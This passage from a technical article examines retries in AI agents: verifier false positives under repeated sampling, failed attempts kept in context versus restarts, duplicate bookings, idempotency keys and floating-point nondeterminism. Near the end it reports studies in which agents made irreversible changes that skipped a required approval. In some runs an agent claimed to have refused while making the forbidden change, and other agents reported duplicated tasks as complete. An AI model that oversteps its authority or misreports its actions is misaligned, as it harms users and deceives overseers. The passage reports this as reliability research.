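| 4 | 51.6% | 19.6% | 72% |
| 10 | 59.1% | 30.5% | 66% |

Most easy tasks pass the check within the first few attempts, so answers accepted later come mainly from hard tasks. An answer accepted on the tenth attempt is correct only about 35% of the time. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit in this example is four attempts, even if attempts are free.

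Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found these effects in programming tasks. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python problems whose unit tests miss many errors. The original tests served as the check, and extended versions with many more tests determined whether an accepted answer was correct. In one problem, a function had to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted them to integers, and the original tests missed the mistake because they contained only integers.

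Accepted answers from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, accuracy among accepted answers was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of retries. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. They attributed this to task difficulty, since most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. They estimated that Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on average 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and that the tests accepted a quarter of wrong answers. At those rates, 96% of accepted answers would be correct for easy tasks, but only 37% for hard tasks.

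To find the best number of attempts on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct accepted answer a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. The share of wrong answers rose much faster for Llama 3.1 70B than for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

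Stroebl and colleagues measured what share of accepted answers were wrong, while Iyengar's analysis of the HumanEval data measured what share of wrong answers the tests accepted. The tests accepted only 1.5% of wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, an older and weaker model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers for the tests to accept. If Vicuna-7B solved 10% of tasks and GPT-4o solved 90%, for example, about 12% of Vicuna-7B's accepted answers would be wrong at Iyengar's rates, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

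More recent work shows that it is difficult to improve a check by repeating it. On MATH-500, at least six of eight judge models accepted a third of the wrong answers. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and Iyengar found almost no change in final accuracy. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine calls raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points.

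Adding tests may not help if the model that writes them shares the misunderstanding behind the programs. *Verification Trap* (2026) examined programming tasks with a false premise in the description, using model-written tests to choose among 64 candidate programs. On an extended version of HumanEval, increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely changed how often the system made an avoidable wrong choice. On MBPP, the improvement was modest.

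Even a very accurate check becomes unreliable on tasks that seldom pass. Suppose it accepts all correct answers, and answers to a particular task pass once in N attempts. From the definition of s, the share of passing answers that are wrong is:

(N − 1) × f/(1 − f)

Suppose a check accepts only 1% of wrong answers. When one attempt in 10 passes, about 9% of passing answers are wrong, and when one in 50 passes, about half are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of training on mathematical solutions, derives a similar result and tests it. Human experts rechecked accepted solutions and found a higher share of errors on problems that had needed more attempts. Judge models underestimated these errors.

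A check can also do harm by rejecting correct answers, especially when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's data from a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, applying a model-based check to a single attempt reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's planning method therefore used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter check for four or more.

### Retries that keep the failed attempt in the context

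The attempts described so far all start from the same context, but agents more often retry with information about the previous failure. When a tool call fails, the surrounding program usually adds the call and its error message to the conversation and prompts the model to continue. The next attempt may then be more or less likely to succeed than the one before.

Yang argues that it is lower, because the failed attempt contaminates the context. In Yang's model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and each later one with a smaller probability p₁. The chance of success within k attempts is:

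p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)ᵏ⁻¹]

The first term is the probability that the first attempt succeeds, and the second is the probability that it fails but at least one of the remaining k − 1 attempts succeeds. If p₁ equals p₀, the expression reduces to 1 − (1 − p₀)ᵏ.

Yang applies this to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 81.2% within three. Independent attempts with the same success rate on every task would have solved 98.6%. Yang's formula matches the measured 81.2% if p₁ is 0.113, which would mean that a failed attempt cuts the chance of success from 76% to 11%. Assuming eight steps per attempt, Yang calculates that the error rate per step rises sevenfold after a failure.

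Yang calculated p₁ from the 81.2% figure, so this match is not evidence for the model. With one unknown and one measurement, the formula could have matched any result from 76.1% to 100%. Differences in task difficulty explain the figures equally well. If Verdent could never solve 18.8% of the tasks and solved each of the others 93.7% of the time, independent attempts would also give 76.1% and 81.2%.

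Verdent's failed attempts may also have stayed in the context. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but does not say what was in the context for each attempt. It compares the procedure to developers' "trials and rollbacks", which might mean that the agent discarded earlier work. In Yang's figures, USEagent and OpenHands fell 37 and 35 percentage points short of what the formula for independent attempts predicts, about twice Verdent's shortfall of 17 points, even though both started each attempt afresh. Yang attributes those gaps to task difficulty, which could also explain Verdent's.

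*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Gumaan gave six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the same failed tool calls and measured how likely they were to repeat them. When the models had four possible calls, their average probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure appeared in the context to 0.54 afterwards. To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the call had worked. The increase was still 83% as large, so the models were mostly copying text they had just seen. Telling them not to repeat the call did not help, but replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the increase.

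These models are far smaller than those behind most agents, but larger ones also repeat themselves. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), agents that used Google's Gemini-3-Flash and planned one step at a time repeated an identical call at least once in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering datasets. They often did so after a call had failed or returned nothing. Agents that planned further ahead repeated identical calls in only 1.9% and 5.9% of tasks.

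Neither study shows how much these repetitions reduce the chance of finishing a task. *PruneTIR* (2026) found that runs with more failed tool calls were more likely to end in a wrong answer, and that errors not fixed within a few turns tended to stay unfixed. But hard tasks cause both failed calls and wrong answers, so this correlation does not separate the effect of the context from the effect of the task.

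### Clean restarts compared with feedback

Researchers can separate the two by causing the failure themselves. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, selected tasks that each model normally completed and interrupted every run with one artificial failure, such as a rate limit or a tool error. Some runs then started again with a clean context and the tools reset. Others continued from where they had stopped, with an error notice in the conversation. When the failure came early, restarting worked better for every model:

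| Model | Completed after restarting | Completed after continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 112 of 120 | 91 of 120 |
| Qwen3 30B at temperature 0.7 | 58 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 31 of 32 | 26 of 32 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 43 of 48 | 29 of 48 |
| Qwen3 4B | 40 of 40 | 24 of 40 |

Task difficulty cannot explain these differences, because each comparison used the same tasks and the same kinds of failure. Restarted runs of Qwen3 30B succeeded 93% of the time, the same as runs without any failure, while continued runs succeeded 76% of the time. Continuing therefore lowered the success rate, but by much less than the fall from 76% to 11% that Yang inferred.

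Energy use also depended on when the failure occurred. After late failures on the model's side, such as rate limits and malformed replies, Qwen3 30B completed 56 of 60 runs with either method. After late tool failures, restarting still succeeded more often, but it repeated most of the task. Overall, restarting used 22% less energy per completed task after early failures, and continuing used 24% less after late ones. Returning to the start of the interrupted turn was a good compromise. After a late tool error, it completed 27 of 30 runs, compared with 28 for a full restart and 24 for continuing, and used about a quarter less energy per run than a full restart.

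These artificial failures were temporary and contained no information about the task. A failed test or a rejected plan may contain information that the next attempt needs, which is the main argument for feedback. A clean restart discards this information and, under greedy decoding, may repeat the mistake. When Gumaan deleted failed calls from the context, exact repeats became 2.6 times as common, because the small models decoded deterministically from the same context that had led to the failure. Sampling at a higher temperature or adding a description of the failure could make the next attempt differ.

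Restarting can also lose runs that would have succeeded. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to stop coding agents that seemed likely to fail. With Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, clean restarts of the stopped runs raised the share of issues solved only from 66.6% to 66.8%. The monitor stopped 39% of runs, about two fifths of which would have succeeded if left alone. Among the stopped runs, restarting rescued 20% of those that would have failed but lost 28% of those that would have succeeded, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

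Wang and colleagues did better by passing on some of the earlier work. They started the new run with a clean conversation but offered the agent its previous code edits, which it could inspect, apply or ignore. This raised the share of issues solved to 71.8%. It used 44% more tokens than single uninterrupted runs, while clean restarts used 18% more. They passed on edits rather than long written summaries because they had noticed that such summaries tied the new run to the old one's reasoning.

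However, written lessons were very useful in *AgentRewind*, by Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026). Their system lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work, restoring the files and the conversation, and adds a short summary of what went wrong. They tested it with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks. Whenever the agent submitted its work, the benchmark reported the first requirement it had not met.

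| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Return to an earlier point, with a summary | 87.8% |
| The same, but keep the failed attempt in the conversation | 65.9% |
| The same, but without the summary | 51.2% |
| The same, but without restoring the files | 43.9% |

These results support both sides of the argument. Keeping the failed attempt in the conversation reduced success by 22 percentage points, as Yang's argument would suggest. Leaving out the summary reduced it by 37 points, to below the rate for continuing. The agents did best when they kept a summary of the failed attempt but not the full record, which fits Gumaan's finding that a description of a failed call does much less harm than the call itself. Summaries may have worked better here than Wang and colleagues' experience would suggest because these agents had received specific feedback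 about what was wrong, whereas Wang and colleagues' runs were stopped because they were predicted to fail.

Returning to an earlier point also beat a full restart that kept the lessons of previous attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Zhuang and colleagues' method completed 83.1% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for restarting with lessons. A full restart discards correct work along with the mistakes. In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and produce a catalogue without altering six test files. Continuing overwrote the test files. Restarting recovered them but lost the repairs, and 26 restarts each failed in some way. The agent completed the task by returning to the point just before the mistake, which kept both the repairs and the original files.

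Restoring the files mattered most in the comparison, because otherwise the next attempt starts with the damage left by the last one, and that damage can accumulate. Zhuang and colleagues' system can undo changes only within the agent's working directory, not network requests or calls to outside services.

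## How a retry changes an agent's plan partway through a task

Many agents work mainly through requests to outside services, such as reserving seats, charging cards and sending messages. Zhuang and colleagues' system could not undo these requests. If a retry partway through a task produces a new plan, the agent carries it out in a world the old plan has already changed.

### How a few words become another strategy

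In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how soon two runs of the same agent diverge. They used the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified and three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and Devstral-2, a much larger coding model. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its task, run its commands and return the results. One was nano-agent, a minimal scaffold they wrote themselves, and the other was R2E-Gym, which has more features. They ran every combination ten times at the temperature the model's developers suggest and ten times at temperature zero, producing 60,000 trajectories.

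They then compared pairs of runs token by token and noted the first position at which the two differed. With nano-agent, the median positions for two of the models were:

| Model | Suggested temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | Token 5 | Token 56 |
| Qwen3-32B | Token 9 | Token 32 |

Setting the temperature to zero delayed the split but did not prevent it, because of small numerical differences between calls. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. A median of 56 tokens is consistent with two runs agreeing on each next token about 98.8% of the time, close to the 99% assumed earlier for a single answer.

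A difference at token 5 may only change the opening phrase, but a case from Django, a Python web framework, suggests how such a difference can grow. The task was to let programmers loop directly over Django's Paginator class, which splits long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B with nano-agent, both at temperature zero, generated the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one run planned to "search" for the class and the other planned to "check" the Django source code. The first run searched a single file whose path it had assumed, while the second searched the whole directory. The searches returned different results, which made the two contexts differ by much more than a phrase. The first run had found the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second examined the code more carefully, found the correct place and solved the task.

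Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the difference at token 94. A single pair of runs cannot establish this, since Qwen3-32B solved only 16.4% of tasks with these settings and the first run could have failed later for another reason. Continuing many runs from each wording would show how much the wording mattered. But their wider results leave little doubt that outcomes often depend on the run. In five attempts with R2E-Gym at its suggested temperature, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of tasks succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, 27% of tasks had such mixed results.

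Two runs can also differ in wording and still take the same action. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models in LIMBO, a simulation of six services, including billing, email and software deployment. Li injected faults into the services' replies. When Li ran the same situation twice, the agent's first action after a timeout was the same in 82% of pairs. A developer who tests a retry two or three times may therefore see the same action each time and conclude that retrying is safe.

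When a program repeats a model call partway through a task, the two draws are like two benchmark runs of the same task, since both start from the same context and may soon diverge. But each benchmark run has its own copy of the files, while any actions taken from the two draws affect the same environment.

### A flight booked twice

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a hotel room in Denver and a flight there for under $400, and to email the itinerary. The agent books the hotel and receives a confirmation. It then searches for flights and finds flight A, which leaves at 9:00 and costs $310, and flight B, which leaves at 11:00 and costs $290.

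1. In attempt 1, the model chooses flight A because it arrives earlier. The airline reserves the seat and charges the card, but its reply is lost.
2. The reservation tool reports a timeout, and the program repeats the step, starting with the model's choice of flight.
3. In attempt 2, the model chooses flight B because it is cheaper. The airline reserves a seat, and this time the confirmation arrives.
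4. The agent emails an itinerary with the hotel and flight B, and reports that it has completed the task.

The traveller has now paid 600 dollars for two flights, but the agent knows of only one:

| Booking | Actual state | What the agent's context contains |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Booked | A confirmation |
| Flight A | Reserved, 310 dollars charged | Nothing, or a timeout |
| Flight B | Reserved, 290 dollars charged | A confirmation |

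Either flight would have satisfied the request, and neither reservation looks unusual to the airline. Duffel, which provides an interface for booking flights, describes the same kind of lost reply between its servers and an airline, where the request times out and the airline ends up with an order that Duffel doesn't know about. The agent's final report is unlikely to reveal the second reservation. In LIMBO, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action.

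The first attempt can also make the model more likely to choose a different flight on the second. If attempt 1 took the last seat at 310 dollars, a new search would no longer show that fare. If the program adds the timeout to the context, the model may treat flight A as unavailable.

How much harm a retry can do depends on its scope, meaning how much of the work the program repeats. The table shows what could follow the lost reply if any new draw chose flight B and the services did not recognise repeated requests:

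| What the program retries | What runs again | What the traveller could end up with |
|---|---|---|
| The tool request | The reservation of flight A, word for word | The hotel and two seats on flight A |
| The model call | The choice of flight | The hotel and flight A, until the program acts on the new choice |
| The step | The choice and the reservation | The hotel, flight A and flight B |
| The whole task | The hotel booking, the search, the choice and the reservation | Two hotel rooms, flight A and flight B |

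If the model's reply was lost, retrying only the model call is safe because the program has not yet acted on the model's choice. Retrying the step is dangerous because the model chooses again after its first choice has taken effect. Retrying the whole task creates the same problem for the hotel, which the agent had already booked. Panigrahy and colleagues found that agents often did better after a clean restart, but those restarts also reset the tools, and a booking agent cannot reset an airline's booking records.

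Repeating the tool request avoids a change of plan but can still duplicate the action. The agent completed the task with every action happening exactly once in 72% of episodes, but this fell to 50% when Li added a layer that silently resent failed requests up to three times.

### Why idempotency keys alone do not prevent this

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate only if the key and the request both stay the same. When a model generates the action again, at least one of them usually changes.

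If the program creates a new key for every tool call, the reservation of flight B arrives with a key that the airline has never seen. The airline then treats it as a new order, even if the agent's plan has stayed the same. *Advanced error handling*, a developer guide from the payment company Stripe, warns that a new key can start a second operation. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent send money through a simulated bank that detected duplicates by their reference number. When they restored the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, it sent the money again in all ten trials, because the model generated a new reference each time. In ten trials without a restore, the agent never sent the money twice.

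Li saw the same problem in a version of LIMBO where every action accepted a key. Some requests timed out but were still in progress when the agent sent them again. The agent reused the original key in 432 cases, none of which produced a duplicate. It made up a new key in two cases, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. Of the 56 cases in which the first request had no key, 68% also produced duplicates.

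A program can instead calculate the key from the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a key made by hashing the agent's identity, the type of action, its arguments and a rounded time. A hash function turns its input into a short code, and different inputs almost always give different codes. Two identical requests sent close together will normally get the same key, but requests for flight A and flight B will get different ones. So will two requests for flight A if the model writes the passenger's name as Robert in one and Bob in the other. The tianpan.co blog post *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* describes the reverse error. If an agent deliberately repeats an action with identical arguments, the service may treat the second request as a retry and ignore it.

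To avoid both errors, the program can base the key on the task. Stripe suggests an ID such as a shopping cart's, and tianpan.co recommends combining the run, step and tool IDs. Both reservation attempts then carry the same key, even though the model has changed the flight. But the service may reject the second attempt. Stripe's servers compare the new parameters with the original ones and return an error if they differ, according to its *Idempotent requests* page. A draft internet standard, IETF's *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), likewise forbids reusing a key with a different request payload.

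An error is much better than a second booking because the traveller has only flight A, although the agent still has no confirmation of it. But if the agent responds by trying flight B with a new key, it double-books the traveller anyway. A service that returned its stored reply without comparing the arguments would answer a request for flight B with the confirmation for flight A, and an agent that did not read the reply closely could email the traveller the wrong departure time.

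An idempotency key also works only for a limited time and only with the service that received it. Under version 1 of its API, Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours and then treat a request that reuses it as new. If flights A and B are on different airlines, neither airline has a record of the key sent to the other. Keys identify repeats of the same request, and booking another flight is a different request even if its purpose is similar.

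### Fixing the chosen action before carrying it out

The double booking happened because the retry reran both the model's choice and the reservation. To prevent this, the program can save the model's tool call before sending the request. It stores the call in a database that survives a crash, along with the exact arguments and a key that the program itself creates.

For the trip to Denver, the program would store "reserve flight A" with key K1 and mark it as pending. After the timeout, it would resend the stored request without calling the model. The airline would recognise K1 and return the original confirmation, which the program would save and add to the context. The model would then choose its next action from a context that shows the traveller has a seat on flight A.

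The program stores the request before sending it. If it sent the request first, a crash before storing it would leave a reservation with no record of the choice that led to it. If the program crashes after storing the request, it may not know on restarting whether the request was sent, but it can safely send it with the same key.

Li proves that an action happens exactly once if its request is resent with the same key until the service acknowledges it. The proof assumes that the service executes each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats and resumes interrupted batches where they stopped. In LIMBO, letting agents attach a key to every action reduced the share of episodes with duplicates from 28% to 4%, since agents usually did so. When a software layer attached the keys automatically, agents completed the task and every action happened exactly once in 99% of episodes.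 Li recommends that this layer assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key that the model supplies on a retry.

A stored action may turn out to be impossible, for instance because flight A has sold out. The agent then needs a new plan, but it must first find out what happened to the old one. Stripe tells developers who want to change a request's parameters to confirm that the original operation did not succeed and is not still running, and then to use a new key. Duffel's error code order_not_created guarantees that the airline created no order and that the customer has not paid. After this error, the agent can choose flight B as safely as it could have the first time.

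A program that fixes the action can still select among several attempts first, as described earlier. It can draw five proposed flights, use a check to choose the best, and store only that one. The program has made no reservations for the other four.

### Checking the state before trying again

Many services do not accept keys, so when a reply is lost, the program has to check whether the action took effect. Expedia Group, whose interface lets other companies sell travel, tells developers to follow a booking request with a lookup, using the reference and email address from that request. It also notes that a new itinerary may take a short time to appear.

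A lookup that finds the booking answers the question, but one that finds nothing does not. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, distinguish three possibilities in the second case. The original request may have failed for good, it may still be in progress, or it may have succeeded without being visible yet. How many times the action happens depends on which is true and on what the agent does next:

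| Agent's decision | Original failed | Original still in progress | Original succeeded but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave the matter unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under their rule, a retry is justified if the original key still protects the operation or the evidence shows that the first request has had no effect and never will. A retry that meets neither condition is unjustified even if it turns out well.

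Liu and colleagues tested how models apply this rule by asking for a single decision after a timeout. They collected 1,728 decisions across four software tasks, such as opening an issue or publishing a release. In one experiment, the prompt gave the original key and explained why reusing it was safe. Some versions also mentioned a useless second key. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called it a "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30, Luna retried with the wrong key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. With three more phrasings of each kind, it reused the original key in 113 of 120 and 27 of 120 decisions, respectively. Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, were correct in all 40 decisions with each of the first two phrasings.

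In a second experiment, which offered no key and only weak evidence, Terra and GPT-5.4 were also affected by the order of the options, choosing to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list. With only four tasks and the models' reasoning switched off, these figures cannot show how often deployed agents make such mistakes. But wording also affected agents in LIMBO, where they worked through whole tasks. When Li removed a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% after faults that a lookup could have resolved. A program can avoid relying on the model's decision by storing the key and resending the request itself.

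Mansoor and colleagues also took this decision away from the model. They wrapped each tool in code that checks the state after an ambiguous failure and resends the same call only if the intended effect is missing. Because the wrapper doesn't call the model again, the arguments cannot change between its attempts, and a key hashed from them stays valid within the same time window. That protection can fail if the wrapper gives up and the model makes a new call.

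A simulation tested the wrapper with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. Each task ran 25 times with the wrapper and 25 times without it at each of three fault levels, for 300 runs in total. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with a duplicate action fell from 72% to 20% for the customer task and from 76% to 20% for the invoice task. The comparison somewhat overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the agent without it was prompted to retry without checking and to omit keys.

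In a separate test on the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues compared the parts of the wrapper:

| Method | Task success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | About 58% | About 42% |
| Check, but never retry | About 80% | About 20% |
| Check, and retry if the effect is missing | About 72% | About 28% |

Checking accounted for most of the improvement. Retrying after the check did not improve results further in this test, perhaps because each retry could introduce another fault or duplicate.

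In Li's results, when a reply was lost after the action had taken effect, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. Li proves that no policy based on lookups alone can avoid such duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can remain in progress. Suppose the request for flight A was either lost or placed in a queue. Until a queued request goes through, every lookup gives the same result in both cases. If the request was lost, the agent must eventually send it again to complete the task. Since the agent cannot tell the cases apart, it will also resend a request that was queued, and if the original is still in the queue at that point, both requests will go through.

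Waiting before the lookup works well if the delay is short and predictable. When requests took 90 seconds to go through, waiting 120 seconds gave the right result in 99% of episodes. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%.

An unreliable lookup can lead an agent to duplicate more actions than it would with no lookup. The strongest models duplicated 28–31% of non-idempotent actions when the service offered a lookup and 13% when it did not. Without a lookup, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who could see what had happened.

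The lookup must also search for the booking that the first attempt may have made. In the Denver example, an agent that has switched to flight B might check whether the traveller has a seat on flight B, find none and book one. It should look for flight A, or for any flight on that trip. The program can look for flight A specifically if it stored that choice before acting on it.

### How the risk of harm grows with each attempt

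A duplicate is not the only harm an agent can do, and every full attempt at a task is another opportunity. The formula for at least one success in k independent attempts applies to damage as well. If each attempt does damage with probability q, the chance of damage in at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) estimated q for nine models over 2,128 runs. Its test, AgentRelBench, gives an agent access to a simulated company database and compares the whole database before and after each run. A change counts as damage if it is irreversible and outside what the task allowed. Skipping a required approval counts as irreversible, because resetting the record afterwards does not supply the missing authorisation. In one task, where the agent had to stop and wait for a review board to approve a change, Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs and passed the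 other 27.

These figures give q = 5/32, or about 16%. Over three full attempts, the chance of at least one correct run would rise from 84% to 99.6%, but the chance of at least one damaging run would also rise, from 16% to 1 − (27/32)³, or about 40%. The program can keep a good attempt and discard the text of the bad ones, but discarding an attempt's text does not reverse changes the agent made to a database.

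The 40% figure assumes that the program runs the whole task three times regardless of the outcome, as could happen if the agent's final report were lost twice. Most programs stop sooner. If an unrelated fault caused the program to repeat one attempt in ten, up to the same limit of three, the chance of damage would be about 17%, barely more than for a single attempt.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and equally risky. Khurdi gave every run a fresh copy of the database, so independence is a reasonable assumption for the measured runs. A real retry would start from the database as the last attempt left it. The next attempt might find the forbidden change already in place and do nothing more, or it might do further damage.

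The 32 runs give only a rough estimate of q. The 95% confidence interval is 5.3% to 32.8%, or 15% to 70% over three attempts. The result comes from a part of the study that Khurdi labels exploratory. Khurdi also designed the tasks to make damage fairly common, so the result does not give the rate for ordinary work.

In some cases, a run that did damage could itself trigger a retry. In 12 of 16 runs of the same task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change while stating that it had refused. A program that retries refusals would treat those runs as if nothing had happened and restart the task with the change already made.

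## Why the same prompt can give different answers at temperature zero

Retrying a request can change an agent's plan even at temperature zero. The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran at this setting typically diverged within a few dozen tokens. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, but the token scores it compares often vary slightly between runs. Computers round the results of additions, so the scores depend on the order of the additions, which can change with what else the server is processing. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in rounding can decide which one is chosen.

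### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation: a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Adding a small number to a much larger one can therefore lose some or all of the small number's digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an AI company's article from September 2025, gives an extreme example:

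(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 + 10²⁰ rounds to 10²⁰, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. Unlike exact addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so grouping the terms differently can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in many random orders and got 102 different totals.

The effect doesn't require such huge numbers, especially in the 16-bit formats that language models commonly use. BF16 keeps only 7 binary digits after the leading one, FP16 keeps 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, just over half of that step, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first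 gives a result that rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1. In FP32, both orders give the same total.

A language model computes sums like these throughout its layers. The score of each candidate token, wᵢ · h + bᵢ, is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products.

### Why random thread timing is an incomplete explanation

A GPU, the type of processor that runs most language models, performs many additions in parallel. A common explanation for varying answers is that the threads doing this work finish in an unpredictable order. Yuan and colleagues, for example, attribute the order of addition to thread scheduling.

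Some GPU programs can give different results on the same input because the order of their additions varies. Suppose 100 cores each add one number to a shared total as soon as they are ready. The hardware ensures that every number is added, but not in any particular order, and the order can affect how the total is rounded. However, Thinking Machines Lab points out that generating text with a language model typically involves no additions of this kind. The kernels, the routines that a GPU runs for operations such as matrix multiplication, normally follow a fixed order. In one test, a GPU multiplied the same two large BF16 matrices 1,000 times and produced the same bits every time.

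Whole models can be just as repeatable. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran 80 agent tasks twice in each of ten configurations, at temperature zero, with one request at a time and no reuse of earlier calculations. All 277,280 tokens and their reported probabilities matched between the two runs. Random thread timing would probably have changed at least some of them.

A kernel can therefore repeat its result exactly for a given batch and still give a different result for the same request in another batch. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested both conditions on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The highest-scoring token never changed in 32,640 steps when they processed the same texts alone twice, but it changed in 62 when they processed them in batches of 32.

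### From server load to a different sum

A server groups requests from several users into a batch because a GPU processes them much more efficiently together than one by one. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a request might share the GPU with three others on the first attempt and with 40 on the retry.

A large batch has enough work for each core to calculate complete sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals. For instance, a sum of 100 numbers might become five sums of 20. Each method always gives the same result for the same numbers, but the two results may differ in their last digits. Small batches may also use different GPU instructions, which add numbers in a different order.

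An operator who knew every request in the batch could therefore predict the output exactly. For an individual user, other people's requests are not part of the input, so the output appears to vary at random. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that changing load is the main reason nearly all language model services vary at temperature zero, and that the same problem affects services running on other kinds of processor. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the developers of a widely used inference server, also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of this variation.

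Changing the batch does not always change the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B. The answer was the same when the prompt ran alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. It differed only in a batch of eight copies, starting at token 58.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the length of the text matters too. With texts of 384 tokens, a batch of eight shifted the gap between the top two scores in 53.5% of steps, while a batch of 32 shifted none. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size they tested made a difference, so a developer who tested only that length would wrongly conclude that the server was repeatable. The same kind of operation gave identical results in every batch on Apple's graphics hardware, so the sensitivity comes from how engineers write the kernels and is not an unavoidable result of rounding.

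### How a near-tie flips

Suppose the refund agent runs on an imaginary GPU that keeps three significant digits, and the agent must choose between looking up the order and escalating the case. The lookup's score is the sum of 12.0 and four contributions of 0.04. The escalation's score is 12.1, whatever order its terms are added in.

| Order of addition | Lookup | Escalation | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
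| Add each 0.04 to the total in turn | 12.0 | 12.1 | Escalation |
| Add the four contributions together first | 12.2 | 12.1 | Lookup |

If the kernel adds 0.04 to 12.0 four times, each sum rounds back to 12.0. If it adds the four small contributions together first, they make 0.16, and 12.16 rounds to 12.2. When the order depends on the batch size, another user's request can affect whether the customer's case goes to a human.

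The rounding in this example is only slightly coarser than in BF16, where numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. Real kernels often keep extra digits while adding, but rounding the results between layers has a similar effect. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared single requests with batches of 32 in BF16, about half the gaps between the top two scores did not change. The changes had a standard deviation of 0.08, and one in a thousand exceeded 0.375. A change of 0.2, as in the example, is therefore unusual but realistic.

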